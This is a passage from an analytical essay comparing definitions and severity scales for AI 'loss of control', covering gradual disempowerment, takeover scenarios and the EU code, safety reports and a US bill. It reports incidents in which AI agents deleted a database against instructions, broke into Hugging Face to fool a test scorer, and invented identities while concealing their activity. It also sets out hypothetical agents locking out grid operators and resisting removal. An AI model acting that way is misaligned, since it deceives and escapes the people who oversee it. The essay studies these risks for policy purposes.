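There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, especially since the appearance of prosperity is one of the easily measured targets. Christiano described to Filan a very rich person who gives orders to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and never finds out whom to hold responsible.

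Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that institutions need people. In early 2025 they estimated that consumer spending made up around 70% of the US economy and that around 60% of income was paid for labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and protected the rulers, strikes and protests would lose much of their force. Institutions would also lose a self-interested reason to look after people, one that exists without anyone voting for it. Kulveit and colleagues think this second loss is easy to underestimate because every society so far has had that reason.

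Trying to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Competition between firms and between countries also makes it hard for any one of them to limit its use of AI.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk also describes a gradual process, but the harm is much more visible. In the summary by Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations wear down a society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In a gradual disempowerment, by contrast, public services might improve every year.

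Loss of control can be both slow and active. Barrett and colleagues list speed separately from the active-passive distinction. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili, a researcher at the think tank, warned of losing control so gradually that nobody notices until it is too late. In her examples, which describe active loss, models withhold information, then mislead people, then act against their intentions.

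#### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that every feedback loop in their accounts makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight over it, perhaps before the technology arrives.

This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they would be poorly directed, and that countries that slowed down would fall behind. These are reasons resistance might fail, but Jedlička is right that nobody has shown it would. A smooth decline over several decades is probably the least likely version.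 Strikes, bans and sharp differences between countries seem more plausible, and some of them could work.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, made the opposite objection to the passive story in the comments on Christiano's essay. He thought its middle stage was unstable. People would either have reasonably well-aligned AI and use it to repair the damage, or have lost the power to reverse things and go on to lose nearly everything, by force if necessary. Christiano agreed that a takeover by robots would follow, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because people could still have done something then. On this view, the passive route leads into the active one, and the point of no return comes before any system has openly defied anyone.

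There is little direct evidence for the passive route so far. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how individual users become disempowered in real conversations with AI systems. To connect this to society, it conjectures that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that fits human values less well. That could happen, but evidence that some users rely on a chatbot too much falls far short of showing that their society can't change course.

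The passive route also fits badly into emergency planning. Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control, to be handled with circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. A circuit breaker needs a measurable trigger, and it is hard to say what that would be if every company and ministry is meeting its targets.

### Was humanity ever in control?

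Some critics reject the idea. "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have," the engineer Edward Lee wrote in TU Wien's 2021 essay *Are We Losing Control?*. Lee finds it absurd to think of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything. He also argues that nobody designs technology from the top down. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that boat builders in Brittany copy the fishing boats that come back, so in a sense the sea designs them. Lee believes software engineers are in a similar position, because their tools and users shape a product more than their own decisions do.

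Chin and colleagues offer a way to answer him. They define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, which doesn't require a single mind or a chain of command. To be in control, an entity must be able to set and change its goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, have enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and have parts whose goals are compatible enough with its own. Humanity has no central authority, but it has sometimes met all four requirements. When scientists found that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, for example, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer began to recover.

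On this account, a group can lose control gradually, and many already have. Klarna, a payments company, gave much of its customer service to an AI system that it said did the work of 700 agents. The system handled routine questions quickly, but service on unusual cases got much worse, and Klarna went back to hiring people. For humanity as a whole, Chin and colleagues worry about how AI affects the way people form goals. They cite a 2023 experiment with roughly 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes, and the shift persisted after they switched it off.

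The sinking of the Titanic illustrates control at different levels. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. The crew lost the ship, but with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most passengers might still have reached New York. Similarly, humanity could lose control of many things and still be able to choose its direction.

The ozone case refutes the claim that humanity never had any control, but it doesn't show that humanity has had much. Chin and colleagues require goals to be achieved *reliably*, and wars that hardly anyone wanted have been much more common than successes like the ozone treaty. Their definition is also so broad that it counts missed trains and lost elections as losses of control, so it can't by itself identify the losses that should worry a government. To do that, it would also have to require that the loss be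 at the highest level and that nobody can reverse it.

Lee's position is closer to theirs than it sounds. He thinks people can nudge technology, and that gentle nudging can turn even a supertanker. Civilizational-scale loss of control could then mean that technology no longer responds to nudging. Humanity would go from a little influence to none, which is a smaller loss than the phrase suggests but still very bad. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, that influence comes from billions of people who buy things, go on strike, vote and sometimes disobey orders. They don't have to act as a single agent to have this influence, or for all of them to lose it.

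### If every system obeyed

Suppose every AI system does exactly what its operator wants. No agent breaks out of a sandbox, lies to a user or resists being switched off. Banks tell their systems to lend profitably, ministries to cut waiting times, political parties to win elections, and generals to keep a military advantage over neighbouring countries. Over thirty years, these organisations stop employing people who could do the work. Then a large majority of the world's voters decides it wants people to make these decisions again.

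The banks have told their AI systems to protect profits, so the systems lobby against the change. The political parties' systems find that a vague promise wins as many votes as a law. One ministry tries to go back to doing the work without AI, but it has no trained staff, waiting times rise sharply, and voters complain. The generals warn that other countries will not follow. Every operator gets what it asked for, but the change the majority wants does not happen.

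In this world, no system has departed from what its operator intended, so there has been no incident-scale loss of control. But if the majority can never get its way, humanity has lost its ability to steer its future. The civilizational meaning is therefore not just a bigger version of the incident meaning, because imagining the Replit deletion on a larger and larger scale would never lead to this world.

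Writers from different fields accept that something like this could happen. Kulveit and colleagues write that societies can drift away from human interests while each AI system follows its local goals. Barrett and colleagues, working from safety engineering, observe that every AI in a larger system might operate exactly as trained and still create hazards. Lee (2024) writes in *Are We In Control?* that even if people make every deliberate design decision ethically, there is little assurance of a good result.

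In the scenario described so far, voters have failed to coordinate, but they have not yet lost the ability to steer their future. If the systems obey, their operators can still order them to stop. The operators would have to act together, but people have managed that before, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

The story becomes a civilizational-scale loss only if something closes off that exit. AI systems might run the operating companies from top to bottom, leaving no person in a position to give the order. The world might have grown too complicated for anyone to tell whether a system had carried out the order. Or the majority might never form, because people's AI assistants had shaped what they wanted. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and any of them could be true even if the AI systems are obedient.

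Even if every AI system obeys its operator, a few hundred people might come to own nearly all the systems. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish such a concentration of power from a transfer of power to AI. It would be a tyranny, and perhaps an unusually durable one, because the systems enforcing it would never refuse an order. Strictly speaking, humanity as a whole would not have lost control, because some people would still have it, but most people would not.

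## Official definitions tested on the same cases

A world of obedient AI systems can count as a loss of control under some official definitions but not others. Six prominent definitions appeared in 2025, and two of them were revised in 2026.

The six definitions differ in authority. The EU's code of practice has legal weight because companies can voluntarily follow it to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition comes from a US Senate bill. The other four come from researchers and expert panels and are not binding, though officials borrow their wording.

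### The wording

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "loss of control" for general-purpose AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Two other texts from that year contain close variants of this wording. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has "human control" in place of "anyone's control", restricts the term to advanced systems, and gives as its example artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people). Scientists and company staff signed a statement with the other variant in Shanghai, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). As Stix and colleagues quote it, the statement requires that the systems be "posing catastrophic and existential risks", where the report has a condition about regaining control.

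In the 2026 edition of the safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) replaced the clause about a clear path with the condition that "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The Singapore group kept the old clause when it revised its text in July 2026 but dropped the mention of artificial general intelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also makes explicit that the term covers "passively ceding control" as well as AI systems actively undermining it.

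The EU code defines the risk quite differently, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*. This definition sets no condition about regaining control or about harm. Companies following the code have to assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

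The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines loss of control by listing seven behaviours, which Stix and colleagues reproduce. An AI system meets the definition if it acts against its instructions or programming, departs from its operators' rules, changes safety constraints without authorisation, exceeds its intended scope, pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The seventh is a catch-all: "or otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

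RAND's 2025 report on emergency preparedness uses "loss of control" for cases where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". The consequences must be unintended and "potentially catastrophic".

### Five cases

Two of the test cases are real. Replit's coding tool deleted Jason Lemkin's database, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The other three cases are invented.

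- In the lockout, AI agents that run a country's electricity grid shut out its human operators and resist removal. After three weeks the government ends the episode by cutting power to data centres and replacing the grid's control equipment. The losses run to tens of billions of dollars.
- In the handover, every AI system obeys its operator, but over several decades people come to depend on the systems so heavily that they cannot, in practice, take the decisions back.
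- In the takeover, AI systems seize power against people's wishes, and nobody ever removes them.

In the table, "contested" means that a careful reader could defend either answer. The EU code has two rows because its definition gives different results when read alone and when read with the rest of the code.

| Definition | Database | Hugging Face | Lockout | Handover | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
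| EU code, definition alone | Contested | Contested | Yes | Contested | Yes |
| EU code, with its systemic-risk test | No | Contested | Yes | Contested | Yes |
| Safety report, 2025 | No | No | Contested | Yes | Yes |
| Safety report, 2026 | No | No | Yes, but contested under the glossary | Contested | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | No | No | Contested | Contested | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | No | No | Contested | Yes | Yes |
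| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RAND | No | Contested | Yes | Contested | Yes |
| IDAIS | No | Contested | Contested | Contested | Yes |

The definitions agree only about the takeover, and even that agreement depends on how the takeover begins. The *International AI Safety Report* says control can be lost when a person deliberately tells a capable system to resist interference and ignore later requests. RAND's definition might not cover this case, because the consequences would be exactly what that person intended.

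### The deleted database

Stix and colleagues count the deletion as a loss of control under the EU code's definition. They argue that the same could be said of an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test, because in both cases the user could not "reliably direct" the system.

The code's wording supports this less firmly than it seems to. Stix and colleagues write about directing an AI *system*, but the code refers to "a model", and its drafters distinguished between the two. The chapter addresses companies that provide the most advanced models, and one of its opening recitals states that the chapter does not apply to AI systems as such. Replit's tool was a system built around a model, so the tool's failure to follow instructions doesn't show that nobody could reliably direct the model inside it. The word "humans" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the user, the developer or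 people in general.

The word "or" causes more trouble because it can be read two ways. Someone who has lost the ability to walk or talk can do neither. If the code uses "or" the same way, control is lost only if people can't direct the model, can't modify it and can't shut it down. The database case would then not qualify, because nothing prevented anyone from changing the tool or switching it off. Stix and colleagues have to read the definition as requiring the loss of only one of the three abilities, which is probably what the drafters meant. A model that nobody can shut down would be alarming even if it still followed instructions, and it would be odd for the code to exclude it.

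The code uses the word "reliably" but doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. Even a reliable car breaks down now and then, so one ignored instruction is weak evidence that people cannot reliably direct a model. A model that ignored one freeze in twenty would clearly fail the test. Most everyday failures are somewhere in between.

The definition alone can be stretched to cover the deletion, but the rest of the code makes this much harder. The code lists loss of control as a *systemic* risk, and an appendix gives such risks three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. A far less advanced program could have deleted one customer's records, which counts against the first characteristic,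 and the loss is far too small to have a significant impact on the EU market. If the appendix is unclear, companies must interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. When the code came out, the chairs who led the drafting likewise wrote that the core of that definition is a risk specific to capabilities at least as great as those of the most advanced models.

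Under the code, the four listed risks "are treated as" systemic, so a company doesn't need to test them again against the three characteristics. A defender of Apollo's reading could cite this wording, but it shows only that every company must assess the risk of losing control of its model, not that each disobedient act is an example of that risk.

The code's definition also describes a risk, and the deletion was an event. A company following the code has to ask whether its model tends to override such instructions in the thousands of products that customers might build with it. If it does, the deletions could together have a significant impact on the market, although Lemkin's alone did not. The Replit case is therefore better understood as evidence about a systemic risk than as an instance of one. (Whether a company must report such an event is a separate matter, which the EU's rules on serious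 incidents decide.)

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers the deletion under the first item on its list. That item also covers a chatbot that answers in French after its user has asked for English. Harm to humanity appears only in the seventh item, and because the items are joined by "or", any one of them is enough. A court could conceivably take "otherwise" to mean that the first six behaviours must also be harmful to humanity, but that would reduce them to examples of the seventh, which seems an unlikely reason to draft six detailed items.

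The remaining definitions exclude the deletion. RAND's definition requires at least potentially catastrophic consequences. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues explicitly separates loss of control from present-day cases of AI behaving in unintended ways, and discusses those cases in a chapter on reliability.

### The Hugging Face breach

The breach fits the EU definition better than the deletion does. OpenAI failed to keep its agents on their task and had trouble stopping them. The breach qualifies if losing any one of the three abilities is enough, but not if people must lose all three, because OpenAI could still have retrained the model.

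The systemic-risk test doesn't give a clear answer, but on balance the breach looks like the kind of event the code's drafters had in mind. The breach plainly depended on advanced capabilities, and the code lists offensive hacking ability and collusion between AI models among the sources of systemic risk. The impact on the EU market is more doubtful, because the actual harm was small. But a company following the code must also consider potential harm, and agents that attack outside companies to pass a test could do a great deal of damage elsewhere.

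The word "potentially" in RAND's definition raises a similar question. The breach probably doesn't meet the definition if the word covers only how bad the consequences at Hugging Face could have become, but it does if the word also covers what the same agents might have done to a power company. The wider reading suits a report on emergency preparedness, since responders have to act before they know how bad an event will be.

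Whether the breach meets the IDAIS definition depends on how "posing" is read. For several days the agents were outside anyone's control in the sense that nobody was directing them. If the phrase about catastrophic and existential risks is a further condition, the breach doesn't meet the definition, because agents looking for a way to fool a test scorer did not threaten humanity's survival. If the phrase only describes where such situations tend to lead, the breach might meet it. Only the first reading explains why the signatories put the phrase in the same sentence as the definition.

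Both editions of the safety report and both versions of the Singapore Consensus exclude the breach. For a time, nobody could see a path to regaining control, but that was because nobody had understood the problem. OpenAI ended the test runs once it understood the problem. If people had to notice a path for it to count as "clear", any undetected fault would be a loss of control until someone detected it.

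*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* appeared in the same month that OpenAI disclosed the breach and describes current AI capabilities as insufficient for a loss of control. That assessment was still correct after the disclosure under the paper's own definition, but it had been wrong for years under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition.

### The lockout and the 2026 revision

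It is unclear whether the lockout counts under the 2025 wording of the safety report, because the definition doesn't specify when to judge whether there is a clear path to regaining control. During the first week the grid's operators might have had no idea how to get back in, but three weeks later they were back in control, so there had evidently been a way. The definition also doesn't specify what makes a path clear. Everyone would have known that the government could cut the power on the first day, so that path was clear, but for three weeks it seemed too terrible to take.

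Stix and colleagues noted in 2025 that the wording left open whether a case counts if people can regain control only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. They leaned towards including such cases. The two Singapore texts share this clause and its ambiguity. The 2025 version adds another ambiguity, since a reader would have to decide whether software for running a grid is "advanced" in the way that artificial general intelligence is.

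The 2026 safety report's chapter on loss of control now includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly". The lockout meets this definition because ending it required very damaging measures, and such measures can cause a large part of the harm. Gruetzemacher, who adopts the new definition, describes them in detail, including separating national networks and shutting down power supplies. He warns that losing power could directly affect people who depend on life support.

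Bengio and colleagues did not make the change throughout the report. The glossary still uses the 2025 definition, which describes a loss of control scenario as one with "no clear path to regaining control". Under that definition, it is again contested whether the lockout counts as a loss of control.

The chapter also uses its new phrase in two ways. The opening summary makes extremely costly or impossible recovery part of the definition of loss of control. A page later, the chapter says that such scenarios vary in severity and that it focuses on "particularly severe" ones, where recovery would be extremely costly or impossible. This suggests that milder losses of control exist but are outside the chapter's focus. The Replit deletion could be a mild loss of control under the second use, but it is not one under the first. The first is more likely to be the intended meaning, because the chapter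 firmly separates loss of control from everyday misbehaviour.

The new condition is looser than the old one in most cases, but not all. If no one could solve a problem for a month and it then turned out to have a cheap solution, it might have met the old condition during that month, but it would not meet the new one.

Neither version requires a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, and accepts that a loss of control could be similar. Under the 2026 definition, agents that spread widely but did little harm would count if removing them was extremely costly. Gruetzemacher reads that definition more narrowly, as limited to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk. This is a sensible scope for his emergency plan, but the definition's wording doesn't require it.

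The IDAIS definition is harder to apply to the lockout. A grid failure of this size is a catastrophe, but the definition's wording is "catastrophic *and* existential", and the country survived. The agents arguably posed an existential risk while they were still in charge and nobody knew what they would do next. Or the signatories may have used "and" loosely, meaning that either kind of danger is enough. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal, RAND and EU definitions, the lockout is clearly a loss of control.

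### The handover

The list in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is by far the broadest of the six definitions on disobedience, and counts even a chatbot using the wrong language as a loss of control. But it doesn't cover the handover, in which humanity permanently loses its say over its own future. No system in that case acts against its instructions, breaks a rule or exceeds its scope. The catch-all item doesn't apply either, because it requires unpredictable behaviour and these systems are entirely predictable.

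At the other extreme, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* clearly includes the handover. Besides the phrase about ceding control, it describes AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. The 2025 version has only the general sentence about systems operating outside human control, and doesn't specify whether giving control away counts. The added words might clarify what the group had always meant or extend it. The first safety report also covers the handover, because it treats passive loss of control as one of two kinds. It notes, however, that researchers had studied this kind very little.

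It is harder to tell whether the 2026 safety report's definition covers the handover. Bengio and colleagues say in a footnote that their chapter on loss of control is about active scenarios, which they distinguish from passive ones, and they discuss some related problems in a separate chapter on human autonomy. The loss-of-control chapter is also in the part of the report about malfunctions. The glossary defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, and no system fails in this way in the handover. All this suggests that the handover is outside the definition. But the glossary also has an entry for "passive loss of control" that describes something very like the handover, and Gruetzemacher takes the report's definition to cover gradual disempowerment.

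His reading is defensible if control is something people hold collectively. He gives the example of people who are "unable to collectively decide to shut them off". Each bank and ministry in the handover can switch off its own system, but nobody can get all of them to do so. Whether the systems are outside "anyone's control" then depends on whether they are considered individually or as a group.

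The same question makes the EU code's answer uncertain. Every operator keeps the ability to direct and shut down the model it uses, but humanity as a whole has lost that ability in practice, because switching everything off would bring down services that people need to live. "Ability" could mean the technical means to shut models down or a realistic option of using those means. The first reading is more natural in a code that concerns companies and their models, and on that reading the handover would fall outside the definition. A company could still examine the handover under other parts of the code, which tell companies to consider risks to democratic processes, economic security and society as a whole, as well as risks from concentration of power.

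Whether RAND's definition covers the handover depends on the word "adequately". No system in the handover is resisting human oversight, so oversight doesn't fail to hold one back. But one might call oversight inadequate if it can no longer change where society is going. The IDAIS sentence is nearly the same as the one in the first safety report, and that report explicitly included passive loss. The signatories in Shanghai may also have understood the sentence to include passive loss, but its wording doesn't make this clear.

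Much of this confusion arises because most of the definitions leave "control" undefined. Chin and colleagues criticise earlier work for discussing how people might lose control, and what would follow, without defining control itself. Two of the 2026 documents do define it in their glossaries, but differently. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability "to influence the behaviour of a system in a desired way". The Singapore text defines it as the activity of monitoring a system and intervening where necessary. People can keep an ability they never use, so the operators in the handover are still in control of their systems under the first definition. Under the Singapore definition, they have given up control if they no longer watch what their systems do, even if the systems would still obey them.

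### Bills since the breach

Legislators can also avoid the phrase "loss of control". Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) names Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as a sponsor. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the power would apply to systems that officials judge capable of causing "catastrophic harm", and that the sponsors cited the breach as a reason for it.

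A test based on what a system could do avoids several of the problems above. Officials would not have to decide who had lost control, or whether there was a clear path to regaining it. They could act against a dangerous system that was still obeying its operator. The Replit tool would be well below the threshold. The handover would probably not meet it either, because it could happen without any single system being capable of a catastrophe.

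Campaigners still use the phrase. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition's letter urging the Senate to set binding safety standards (ARI 2026). The signatories warn of "plausibly existential risks to humanity", and two paragraphs later they accuse AI companies of not being fully open about "loss-of-control incidents" with unreleased models, without defining the term. Senators would conclude that such incidents happen every day if they used the definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but that none has ever happened if they used the one in the 2026 safety report.

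## Scales and separate terms proposed to tell the meanings apart

Researchers have proposed grading scales and separate terms to distinguish the meanings of "loss of control", which can refer to both a deleted database and the end of human self-government. The same event often gets different grades on different scales, mainly because some scales rank the harm done and others rank how the AI system behaved.

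### Apollo's three bands

Stix and colleagues divide events into three bands. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. They classify the Replit deletion as a Deviation, which they don't regard as a loss of control. They argue that the EU code was probably not meant to cover such cases, even if its wording could include them.

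Stix and colleagues derived the bands by applying three filters to the 130 academic, think-tank and government works in their review. First, a work had to contain a scenario, meaning a detailed story or argument about how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Second, the scenario had to fit at least one of the definitions in the EU code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the first International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus, and 40 scenarios did. Third, the outcome had to be concrete enough to estimate its economic cost, which left 12. For half of these, they used an existing estimate for the same or a very similar event, and for the rest they made a rough calculation.

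They then converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The figure of 5.5 × 10^14 dollars, or $550 trillion, is roughly the cost they assign to human extinction, which therefore scores 100. A loss of $1 scores 0. Using logarithms lets very different costs fit on one graph. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion. The line falls at about 62, which is 100 times the logarithm of 1.4 billion (about 9.15) divided by the logarithm of 550 trillion (about 14.74). Stix and colleagues chose the highest threshold available. The assessment used a lower one, $100 million, for hurricanes, earthquakes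 and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure.

Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the Bounded band, and the other four, all extinctions, fell in the Strict band. None scored below 62. Stix and colleagues infer that writers use "loss of control" only for events above the national threshold, and that nothing AI systems had done by late 2025 qualified.

### Problems with the prices

Stix and colleagues published these calculations in an appendix, so anyone can check them. Some rest on very rough assumptions. In one scenario, AI email assistants gradually make people anxious about writing to each other, and it takes years for everyone to notice. Stix and colleagues assumed that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder would rise by one percentage point. That would add 2.74 million people, each with $2,305 in extra medical costs, for a total of $6.32 billion a year, which makes the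 scenario a Bounded loss of control. If they had assumed a rise of a fifth of a point, the cost would have been about $1.3 billion and the scenario would have been a Deviation. The event also doesn't seem difficult to contain, since the makers could change their product once they understood the problem.

A footnote in the main text gives $30 billion as the lowest cost among the 12 scenarios, but the appendix lists the email assistant at $6.32 billion and a theft by an AI system at $3 billion. The appendix figures are more believable because the appendix shows how they were calculated. Both scenarios are still above the threshold, but much closer to it than the footnote suggests.

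At the other end of the scale, the price of extinction is an average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and a $600 trillion estimate that the American judge Richard Posner made in 2004, valuing each life at $50,000. US regulators usually value a life at around $10 million. At that price, a pandemic that killed 55 million people would score 100, the same as extinction, although more than 99% of humanity would survive it.

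The graph has separate axes for severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both because few of the scenarios describe in any detail how hard the event would be to stop. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. They justify this by arguing that harm usually costs more the longer it lasts, as in blackouts and recessions. That is reasonable for a blackout, but not for an agent that copies itself across thousands of rented computers and does little with them. Its low cost would put it in the Deviation band, which is supposed to contain only events that are easy to stop. Conversely, an AI system that caused a $5 billion explosion at a chemical plant would count as Bounded even if someone switched it off a second later. Stix and colleagues list such mismatches first among their questions for future research.

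The need to put an economic cost on each scenario also affected which ones Stix and colleagues kept. They acknowledge that extinction is easy to price because everything is lost, but the cost of a slow loss of political influence is hard to estimate. They left disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature". Even so, one of their four Strict scenarios describes permanent disempowerment, which its author, the philosopher Leonard Dung, defines as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. They priced it as extinction because Dung considers extinction its most likely form. But a world in which humanity was powerless and comfortable might be richer than today's, in which case its economic cost would be zero. Stix and colleagues write that the Strict band begins where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense, yet their formula could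 give that outcome a score of zero.

Stix and colleagues looked for writing on the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that mostly have disasters in mind. Engineers' incident reports would have supplied many examples that did little harm. The finding about how writers use "loss of control" therefore holds for one literature, and is weak evidence of how journalists, regulators or engineers use the term.

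Stix and colleagues say that the boundaries between the three bands are not exact, but an official can still use them to tell a problem at one company from a national emergency. The Bounded band is too wide to help much beyond that. Its upper edge is nearly 400,000 times its lower edge in dollars, so it includes both the email assistant and a plague that kills about 30% of humanity.

### IST's warning levels

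*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, IST, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to spot approaching threats. It lists seven kinds of behaviour that could signal a coming loss of control: scheming, deception, manipulation, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, gradual drift away from alignment, and goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation. Each kind of behaviour is an "indicator", and each documented case is an "indication". The scale depends on how many indications there are and where they appear.

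| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
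| 5 | Fundamentally compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and harm at scale |

A level on this scale is a warning about what might be coming. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe loss of control itself as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. "Level 2", coloured yellow on their chart, therefore doesn't mean that a second-degree loss of control has occurred, although a newspaper reader could understandably think so.

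In August 2026, IST said it placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from the test environment into real systems, and because the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases all pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources.

The published criteria support a higher rating. IST found two indicators in the Hugging Face breach, including goal misgeneralization, and two indicators in the same system is a criterion for Level 3. In the AISI case, where an agent invented identities to get malicious code approved, IST found unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. Three indicators in a single case is a criterion for Level 4. So is strategic concealment, which seems to describe an agent editing its earlier activity to look harmless. IST didn't explain why it stopped at Level 2. It could argue that a case must meet all the Level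 4 criteria, and AISI found no resulting harm, but that wouldn't keep either case out of Level 3.

The difficulty arises because IST's scale combines two kinds of warning system. It was modelled partly on the UK's terrorism threat level, which describes the situation in a whole country, and partly on a US government schema for cyber incidents, which grades one event at a time. "Widespread production incidents" therefore describes the overall situation, while three indicators in one case describe a single event. Level 2 was a fair description of the overall situation in early August, when a handful of cases involving two developers' models had come to light, but it looks too low as a grade for the AISI case alone.

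### Accidental and adversarial losses

Gruetzemacher's taxonomy of May 2026 is meant for people who have to respond to an emergency. He sets aside cases where regaining control is impossible and classifies those where it is extremely costly by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. An accidental loss of control happens without such intent, when people have become too dependent on AI or AI systems interact too fast for anyone to oversee.

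The cause determines the response. An adversary adapts, so responders need increasingly severe measures and must keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. An accident should end once something breaks the connection between the parts, and an automatic cut-off can do that.

Gruetzemacher then describes four types of adversarial case and four types of accidental case. Adversarial cases vary by how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. They range from a capable and entrenched "rogue AI" to a "nuisance rogue", which might resist shutdown but lacks the ability or access that would make it hard to contain. Accidental cases vary by speed and entrenchment. "Slow capture" is a loss of control that takes years, as people's skills and oversight decline. The mildest accidental type is "sub-LOC", in which oversight has weakened but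 a straightforward path back to full control remains.

He also defines three classes of response. Class 0 disrupts a single data centre at most. Class 1 restricts things like networks, computing clusters and robots, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as the power supply. The classes measure the disruption caused by the response, which can differ greatly from the damage done by the AI system. Class 0 includes events that a developer can "trivially" stop, even though such events don't meet Gruetzemacher's own definition of loss of control.

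### The same cases on each scale

The table applies the three schemes to six cases. Three are hypothetical: the lockout, in which agents shut a country's grid operators out for three weeks; the handover, in which obedient systems end up in control of decisions and people can't take that control back; and a permanent AI takeover. Stix and colleagues rated the Replit deletion, and IST rated the breach and the AISI case. The other entries follow from the published wording.

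| Case | Apollo | IST | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Deviation | Level 2 | Sub-LOC |
| Hugging Face breach | Deviation | Level 2 (Level 3 by the wording) | Sub-LOC or nuisance rogue |
| AISI exercise | Deviation | Level 2 (Level 3 or 4 by the wording) | Sub-LOC or nuisance rogue |
| Lockout | Bounded | Level 5 | Extremely costly, adversarial, Class 1 |
| Handover | Out of scope | Level 0 | Accidental, slow capture |
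| Permanent AI takeover | Strict | Level 5 | Impossible to regain control |

The Hugging Face breach is a Deviation on Apollo's scale because it cost little. Even if the cleanup had cost $100 million, the breach would have scored only 54. It fits the band's description less well, since a Deviation is supposed to be simple to stop and OpenAI needed days to bring its agents under control. The same behaviour directed at a hospital network might have been classed as Bounded.

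IST ranks behaviour, so the breach would get the same level whether or not anyone lost money. IST considered the AISI case the most worrying of the summer because it showed several indicators at once. It would rank last on a scale of harm, since a human maintainer refused the code and nothing happened. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* is a purer harm scale, which uses a language model to rate incidents from negligible to catastrophic on each of 13 types of harm. Disobedience is not one of them, so an agent that defies its operator without hurting anyone gets the same rating as one that behaves perfectly.

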